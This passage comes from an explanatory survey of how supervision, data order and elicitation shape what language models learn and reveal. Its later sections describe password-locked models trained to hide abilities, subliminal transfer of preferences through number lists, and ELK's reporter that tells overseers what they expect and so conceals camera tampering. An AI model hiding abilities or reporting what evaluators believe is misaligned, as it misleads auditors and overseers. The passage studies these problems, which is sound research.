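Much of the solution is built into this network. A fixed layer converts the sum of two bits into their parity, and the attention scores depend only on position, so training only has to find the right pairs of positions. The matching lower bound for training without intermediate steps is also limited. It assumes that an adversary can choose the errors in the gradient, and with a polynomial number of examples, it rules out success only within a certain polynomial number of training updates.

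The second theorem covers training without teacher forcing. The model builds on its own earlier outputs, although the loss still compares each output with the correct partial parity. To stop early mistakes from spreading, a filter blocks each level of the tree until the level below gives informative outputs on random unlabelled inputs. Learning then takes log₂ k steps for k relevant bits, one for each level.

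In experiments with 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, training on final answers alone made no progress. Adding step labels without teacher forcing or the filter improved many intermediate results, but final-answer accuracy stayed at chance because the last step is useless until every level below it works. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter to the step labels solved the task.

### How many examples the steps save

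The theorems above are mainly about computation. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) instead studied how many examples a learner with unlimited computation needs. In their model, one unknown rule produces the next token from everything written so far, and the final answer appears after T applications of the rule.

If the learner is given the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of steps, T, provided the class of possible rules has finite VC dimension. Earlier work by Joshi and colleagues had left open the possibility that this number grows logarithmically with T. If the learner is given only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class. For a chain of 1,000 steps, learning from final answers alone might take about as many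 examples as learning from a single step, or about a thousand times as many.

*CoT Information* (2025) explains why a learner that sees the chain of thought needs fewer examples when the class of rules is finite. A learner that sees only final answers can discard a wrong rule only when the rule gives a wrong answer, so the number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε for a target error of ε. A visible chain also lets the learner discard rules that reach the right answer by a different route. If every rule that errs on 1% of final answers differs somewhere in its chain on 20% of inputs, the learner needs roughly a twentieth as many examples.

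### Labels on outcomes and labels on steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train models on problems that take many steps. They can score only the final answer (outcome supervision) or score each step (process supervision). Step scores can show where a solution went wrong, even when the mistake led to the right answer. They are expensive because people usually have to read every line.

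In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of training a verifier, a model that judges candidate solutions, for mathematics. They compared training on human judgements of every step with training on final answers. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), training on every step improved performance by about 8% over training on final answers.

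Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that such a difference need not come from a lack of information in the outcome labels. They consider a learner that records sequences of H states and actions, together with one total score for each sequence. The learner chooses the reward function, from a given class R, whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error. If the true reward function is in the class, then for any new policy (a rule for choosing actions) the error in its estimated value is, up to constants, at most

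H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N).

N is the number of recorded sequences, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures how well the recorded data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old policy did. Methods that use step scores also depend on C, so using outcome labels instead introduces at most an extra factor polynomial in H.

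A reward function learned from the totals of whole sequences can still give the right totals for a new policy, even if it overrates the first half of each sequence and underrates the second half by the same amount. When many different first halves lead to the same state, each occurs with many different second halves, because what follows depends only on that state. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if they are nearly the same for every first half, and then they also cancel for a new policy that passes through the state.

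C can be very large for language models. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, the new one always takes the first action, and actions do not affect later states. The first action is only twice as common at each step as before, so C is 2, although the complete sequence is about a million times as common. In a language model that writes token by token, however, the state is the entire text so far. Every action therefore leads to a different state, which makes C as large as the ratio for complete sequences. For this reason, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem gives much less reassurance about ordinary language models than about, for example, robots that return to the same states.

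The theorem does not conflict with the exponential advantage of step labels for parity, because Jia and colleagues count examples, while Wies and colleagues count computation. The theorem assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, however long the search takes. By that standard, the 100-switch lamp does not need step labels either, because 110 final labels almost certainly determine the wiring. But for some functions, no efficient learner can carry out the search.

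The reward and parity problems also differ in which labels are missing. In the reward problem, the learner sees every state and action and lacks only their scores, while in the parity problem without step labels, it never sees the partial results. A language model that writes out its reasoning and receives a score for the final answer is between these cases, because its steps are visible but, early in training, may not be the ones that solve the problem.

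Jia and colleagues attribute any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision mainly to limitations of algorithms. The parity results are compatible with this explanation, but if the relevant cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these limitations apply to every efficient algorithm, so a better one is not always available.

### The order of the data

Even without new labels, rearranging the data can change what a model learns. A model that predicts text from left to right treats whatever comes first as input and whatever comes later as the thing to predict. If each line of a dataset lists two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict. If the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it. Shannon entropy is the same for both orders because

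H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

Finzi and colleagues proved that time-bounded entropy does not obey this rule if one-way permutations exist, which are one-way functions that only rearrange the strings of each length. They also tested a transformer on eight steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton whose outcome looked like noise to their models after 48 steps. The transformer learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as Shannon entropy allows, but its loss stayed above that limit when it had to predict the starting row from the final one.

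Their chess experiment used games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves of each game and then the final position of the pieces, while the other put the final position first. A model can work out the position mechanically from the moves, but to work out the moves from the position it must infer how the game might have gone. With enough training computation, the position-first data gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, the measure of how much structure a model absorbs. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

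They then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models were equally accurate on puzzles that ask for the best next move, but the model trained on position-first data was clearly better at estimating which side is ahead and by how much. The model with the higher training loss therefore transferred equally well or better. This fits the idea that the harder order forced the model to learn more about positions, but part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The estimation task gives a written position as input, and only the position-first model had been trained to use positions that way.

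### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In the chess experiment, what the model extracted depended on the order of the data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, it depends on the learner, even when the data stay the same. One language model, the teacher, is told to love some animal and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on these lists and sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

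Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when this happens, mainly with a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the addition. B and A are narrow matrices, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The students trained on 10,000 number lists and then answered 50 questions about their favourite animal 100 times each.

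Before training, 8.9% of the answers contained "wolf". For students of a wolf-loving teacher, the rate depended strongly on the rank:

| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing "wolf" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Transfer peaked at other ranks for other animals, such as rank 8 for "cat", and "dolphin" did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

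The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The figures above come from students that trained and answered questions under Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Changing the prompt gave these results at rank 32:

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Answers containing "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
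| Qwen | Empty | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The 19.9% in the third row probably reflects the ChatGPT prompt itself, because it hardly changed with rank, and students trained with an empty prompt had a similar rate. A match between training and testing mattered most. Most of the effect went away when Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and most of it remained when they left the changes on only at that word.

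Full fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA can, so it could have found the same solution, but it found a different one. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can imitate the teacher's numbers either by learning the digit patterns directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them. The numbers contain information, in Shannon's sense, about the preference, but whether a student extracts it depends on the student's starting weights, the training method and the prompt.

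In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction given to the teacher acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the effect. Vectors that did not make the original model prefer an animal also did not transfer the preference through training. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between them. These researchers too found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

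The two studies have conflicting results on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues report that training with plain SGD does not pass on the preference, while Nief and colleagues found SGD about as effective as AdamW, the usual choice. Their training settings differed, and neither study resolves the question.

The claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is well supported for the setting they examined, which is small open models that pick up preferences through number lists. Even there, rank is not the whole explanation. AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rank, but they also restored a failed transfer at rank 128 by training only the early layers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the effect to eight new fine-tuning tasks, where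 its strength varied widely between animals. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all. All of those students used LoRA, so the results do not show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

The largest gap concerns closed models. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its training method. If the service uses LoRA, those results may have the same explanation, but outsiders cannot check. Nief and colleagues also do not explain why Llama 3.1 shows almost no effect or why different preferences transfer best at different ranks. The effect could still be harmful even if it is an artifact, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA and a matched prompt can push the rate above 95%.

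### Who can supply the steps

Step labels can turn an infeasible problem into an easy one, but someone has to know the steps. To write down the running totals for the lamp, a person must know which switches are wired, and could therefore just tell the learner which ones they are. Malach makes the same point about the general theorem, whose training data come from a model that already computes the target, and warns that such data may be costly or even impossible to obtain.

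For a pseudorandom function, showing the intermediate steps of its computation would reveal the secret. In the tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues, anyone who has an intermediate string can compute every output below it. The key's owner could make the function learnable by publishing these strings, but nobody without the key could produce them.

Many practical tasks are less extreme, and a few steps might be enough for them. Wies and colleagues supplied more partial parities for longer inputs, and they left open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

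Developers can also derive step scores from outcomes by letting a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues proved that a score based on how much a step improves the expected result, compared with the model's average choice at that point, preserves the best policy. Using the raw success rate as the score can favour a worse policy. This approach needs a model that sometimes makes use of a good step. On a long parity problem, a model that still guesses the remaining steps is right half the time whatever came before, so every step gets the same score.

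Supervising a model by its final answers requires someone who can recognize a right answer. When a question is beyond the people overseeing the model, they may know neither the answer nor the steps that lead to it. Their best hope is that they can still check a step they could not have produced. Proposals such as debate, in which two models argue before a judge, depend on checking being easier than producing.

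## Facts a model has stored and does not produce when asked

Overseers who cannot work out an answer may still be able to get it from the model if the model stored it during training. A wrong reply does not show whether the model stored the answer. The model may never have stored it, may have stored it in a form that the question does not retrieve, or may have retrieved it and then output a different answer.

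In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for the first two possibilities using only a model's replies. They take a fact from a Wikipedia page and give the model the page's text up to the words that state it. Developers usually train models on Wikipedia, so this probably recreates the context in which the fact appeared during training. If the model usually completes the text correctly, they count the fact as encoded. They then ask ordinary questions about the fact without the surrounding text. If the model cannot produce an encoded fact in reply, they count this as a recall failure.

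A researcher can test for the third possibility by changing the circumstances of a question without adding any clue to the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Such a model can produce the better answer, but it may not have recalled and withheld that answer each time it gave a worse one. Stronger evidence of withholding would be written reasoning that names the right answer, followed by a reply that gives a different one.

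| State of the fact | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The original text, up to the missing words | Wrong even here |
| Stored but not recalled | Ordinary questions without the text | Right with the text, wrong without it |
| Recalled but not stated | The same question from a different asker, or with written reasoning | The answer changes with the asker, or contradicts the reasoning |

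The first test can never be conclusive, because some untried prompt might still bring the fact out.

### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what each model had read. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. They fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

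This design separates eliciting stored facts from teaching new ones. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to respond to a question, but not the answers for the second half of the people. Each birth date was chosen independently at random from 67,200 possibilities, so the answers about other people gave none of the 16 bits needed to specify it. Apart from lucky guesses, a right answer had to come from the biographies.

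Models trained on one biography per person reproduced their training text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, however, a model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and varying only the sentence order gave 70%.

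Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find where in a biography the model could first predict each detail. With one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They concluded that the model had linked the employer to all the earlier details rather than to the person's name. A question about someone's employer contains the name but none of those details. Birth dates came right after the name, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them correctly. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six details right after the name, because the name was the only reliable clue to them.

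This account suggests that a model could retrieve the employer more slowly by first reciting the biography from the name onwards, producing the missing details along the way. The test required an immediate answer, so the model could not do this.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about the first half into the original training, instead of adding them afterward, accuracy on the second half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The facts and questions were the same in both cases, but training on the questions early led the model to store the facts in a more accessible form. Rewording only some people's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about the others.

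### The reversal curse

The order of words within a single sentence can have a similar effect. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings that kept its order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to show the model that such statements are reversible. The largest model gave these results:

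| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model trained on statements that put the name before the description gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Rewording the training statements did not help, presumably because every version kept the same order. GPT-3 models of every size reversed a statement almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so the model did not lack the necessary logic.

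Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Privacy training may also have made the model decline to give some answers it could recall.

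The main explanation is left-to-right prediction, which also made the order of the data matter in the chess experiment. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. Models with other training objectives do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

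Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation more directly. They trained models to fill in hidden words, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first name in a statement from what followed. Accuracy on reversed questions ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the dataset and method, but in three datasets it fell to zero when they never hid the first name. The models also seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The internal states for the two were far apart, and linear probes found no distinctive link between them, though a more complicated link might exist.

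*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. Such methods teach the reversed fact as well as the original, so they do not show that the model had already stored the reversed one.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved models' answers to reversed questions without training them on the reversed facts. They added training statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which don't mention her husband. In a model with a billion parameters, success on reversed questions rose from nearly zero to about 50%.

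They also proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer. A simplified version treats the weights as a table that scores each answer for each name in a question. Suppose the original fact is that Alice's husband is Bob:

| Name in the question | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, from the added statement | 1, from the original fact |
| Bob | not trained | 1, from the added statement |

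Gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows resemble one another or contain mostly zeros. With the original fact alone, the norm is smallest when the other three entries are zero. Once three entries are 1, the norm is smallest when the fourth is also 1, which links Bob to Alice. The proof assumes part of the reversal, namely that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

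Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest a deeper cause: transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. They built a different kind of model that avoided the curse without reversed data, which fits their suggestion. But the success of hidden-word training shows that the training objective matters too.

### Right answers that sampling almost never produces

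A model might also store a fact in a form that lets it recognize the answer but not produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by scoring many possible answers to the same question. It pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and defines the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is 1 when every correct answer scores above every incorrect one.

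The study compared external and internal scores. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would generate an answer or call a proposed answer true. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and answer.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model was most likely to generate "BMW". "Volvo" ranked above the other three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranked below all four, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave a K of 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1.

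Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, internal K was on average 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it never appeared. In 9% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate.

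The probe could not have learned these particular facts from its training questions, which were about different facts. But it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions to detect signs of correctness, and the external scores had no such training, which may explain part of the gap. The study also tried only three external scores, and another prompt might have revealed more.

The probe also receives the correct answer as part of its input, so a high score shows recognition, which limits the probe's practical use. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's usual answer. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but only someone who already knew the answer could ensure that.

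### Recall in the leading models of early 2026

Calderon and colleagues applied their behavioural tests to 13 models and 2,150 facts. They asked each question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable replies were right. A fact counted as encoded if it passed at least one of two tests that included the original text, and as known if it passed all four ordinary questions, two in the same direction as the text and two reversed.

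GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least popular pages and 99.5% from the most popular, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. These models' successors may do better.

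Part of the gap between encoded and known facts follows from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real failures tend to occur together, so the effect is probably smaller. GPT-5 also recalled only 82.9% of encoded facts on questions that kept the original direction, so requiring reversed answers does not explain the whole gap.

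GPT-5's rate for reversed questions was 74%. In multiple-choice tests, however, Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder for most models. They infer that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The result doesn't fully support that inference, because a multiple-choice question displays the possible answers, and a model could check each one using the original direction alone. For instance, it could recognize Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by recalling who his mother is.

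When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their weights did not change and they received no new information, so they were not learning the facts from the test. The lower rate suggests how often reasoning succeeds by inference or guesswork, although the encoding tests may have missed some stored facts.

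Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple questions that need no logical steps. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, sometimes nearly doubling it.

Some of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Adding more filler stopped helping after a certain length, and filler never matched the benefit of reasoning when they sampled many answers.

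Recalling related facts accounted for much of the rest. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues took such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the others as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. Recalling related facts is similar to the slower route through the biographies, where each detail helps the model recall the next.

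False facts in the reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the same set of questions, its answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Models also do not automatically use the reasoning that works best for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that they recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, could also improve how they retrieve stored facts.

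### Abilities behind a password

A model can also have a skill that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it. A request to act as a professional translator would be reasonable, but a prompt that included a French–English dictionary would not, because it would supply much of the ability.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately hid abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred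 examples, perhaps because each answer gives the model less to learn from.

This is strong evidence of elicitation, because one program is far too little to teach a model to code, and the model could already code when given the password. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had a different password.

Fine-tuning failed on the single biographies but worked well here, probably because the password-locked model already had a complete method for answering the question and only had to use it under more prompts. The biography model had no direct link from a person's name to their employer, so fine-tuning had no such method to activate.

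Reinforcement learning also often worked when people could recognize good answers but not demonstrate them. It was less reliable because training could reward good answers only if the locked model produced some, and a model locked to imitate a very poor mathematician rarely did.

Abilities that become hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. The researchers also did not try to make the lock resist fine-tuning, though a developer who wanted to mislead an auditor might.

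### Telling elicitation from teaching

Testing a model on new questions can show whether training elicited knowledge or taught it when the answers are unrelated facts, as with the biographies. The test is less conclusive for skills, because training on some arithmetic problems can teach a model to solve others. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell the two apart either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model could not have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

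Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much a model has to absorb from the examples. Two models may start with the same score, although one has a hidden ability and the other has none. For n training examples, they define

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples).

This excess description length (EDL) resembles the area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity. Suppose two models start at chance on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit, and end at 0.1 bits after 10,000 examples. If the first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after ten examples, its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits, which suggests elicitation. If the second model's loss falls steadily throughout, its EDL is about ½ × 0.9 × 10,000 = 4,500 bits, which suggests teaching.

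A few bits can be enough to elicit an ability because they only have to select something the model can already do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply with the number or describe the question as simple addition, and one example can show which reply the trainer wants. Learning the format of an answer can also lower the loss quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

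The measure cannot always distinguish stored information from newly learned information. A new but very simple rule, such as always answering "yes", also takes few bits to learn. A fact stored in an inaccessible form might take as many bits to bring out as a new fact takes to teach. The result also depends on the training method, so a comparison between two models should use the same method for both.

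Most of these experiments also rely on people who can supply or recognize right answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed the demonstrator but often still did far worse than they could with the password. An auditor with only those demonstrations would see an improvement but could not tell how much ability remained hidden.

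## Honest answers as a training target

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can bring out a hidden ability when people can supply or recognize good answers, but for some questions nobody can do either. For example, a model might predict the consequences of a plan that no person understands, and its owner would want to ask it what the plan will do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts it has worked out but its overseers cannot observe.

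### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's main part, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to the owner.

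Some sequences produce good footage without protecting the diamond. One might let a thief replace it with a fake, and another might make the camera show an old picture. The owner can't tell these outcomes from success by watching the footage. But if a predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show the diamond after a thief has taken it, its internal computation probably represents the tampering in some form, and so contains the information the owner wants.

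Extra cameras might help for a while, but the security system would then search for plans that look good on every camera. Christiano and colleagues instead add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations simple enough for people to label confidently, in the hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

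Two different reporters would do well in this training. An honest reporter finds where the predictor represents the diamond's position and translates that into an answer, so it gives the answer to which the predictor assigns the highest probability. An evaluation simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what the person who labels the examples would conclude, and gives that answer. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator.

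| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Evaluation simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and replaces the camera's signal with perfect false footage | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

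Both reporters answer the first three cases correctly, and a million more examples like them would not distinguish the two. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such training rewards a model no more for telling the truth than for saying what its questioner believes. The fourth case is the one the owner most needs to detect. A system that searches for plans with reassuring footage and answers may choose undetectable tampering if the reporter is an evaluation simulator.

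### Truthfulness and honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each relevant quantity and arrows from causes to effects. A node can represent a chance event, an agent's decision or a reward. An agent making a decision can observe the quantities whose arrows point to that decision.

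In a diagram of the vault, the diamond's position, Y, affects the footage. Both the agent and the evaluator see the footage, and the reward depends on whether the agent's answer, D, matches the evaluator's verdict, E. No arrow runs directly from Y to the reward, because the evaluator cannot see Y.

A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to it, and latent otherwise. A variable can be latent for both an agent and its overseers but much easier for the agent to infer. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive the drone's laser measurements, but only the drone may be able to work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

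An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, which means that for every possible value y,

P_A(Y = D | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee follows one of their rare wrong calls, the decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. That decision is also honest, although the information needed to get it right was available.

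Developers usually can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them. But they can reward true answers to questions they can check, and an agent that seeks this reward does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the agent's observations determine the answer and its model of the world is accurate enough.

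This definition of honesty allows some unhelpful answers. If the predictor assigns a 60% chance that the diamond is safe and a 40% chance that it is gone, the honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" is "yes", though the owner would probably want to know about the 40% chance that it is gone. Friedl and colleagues note that asking for a probability instead of a best guess would require a different definition.

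### What the two theorems prove

The theorems concern robustly capable agents. Such an agent chooses a policy that earns the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators whose mistakes the agent can predict. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or incorrect, and an agent earns a reward for matching the label. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, the most likely label for each program is still the right one, so honest answers earn the most reward. But if the engineer approves 80% of programs that contain a certain subtle bug, an agent that recognizes the bug is rewarded 80% of the time for calling such a program correct and 20% of the time for calling it incorrect. By the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The labels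 then favour the evaluation simulator over the honest rule.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no such mistakes during training. Under every condition in S, the set of training conditions, the answer most likely to be true is also the evaluator's most likely verdict, but the two differ under some condition outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

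The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Under the training conditions, the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that matches the evaluator perfectly under all conditions therefore also gives the best possible answers throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Outside the training conditions, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general version for any two goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere.

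This is a failure of identifiability, as with the shop's log of winter days, which fitted both "closes at five" and "closes at dusk". A learner with unlimited computation could list every possible reporter and discard any that contradicted a label. The same procedure would leave only the right wiring for the 100-switch lamp, but for the vault it would leave at least two reporters, and no amount of computation on the same labels would separate them.

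Computation could still help by improving the evaluator. If people and their tools could study the vault until they understood every possible trick, they could label the fourth case correctly. That would add data, and the theorem would no longer apply to an evaluator who was right everywhere. Christiano and colleagues exclude this approach when it is expensive, because they want a method that costs only slightly more than training the original system. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive to skip the method.

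### When the honest reporter is more complex

Theorem 5.2 doesn't predict which reporter will result from training. Christiano and colleagues are separately concerned that training may favor the evaluation simulator because it is simpler or faster to run.

The honest reporter may be more complex than the simulator. The simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, and the size of that model depends only on the person. The honest reporter needs only a translation for each human concept, but the translation can grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room atom by atom, translating its description into "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could be very complicated.

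One example of this is set in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

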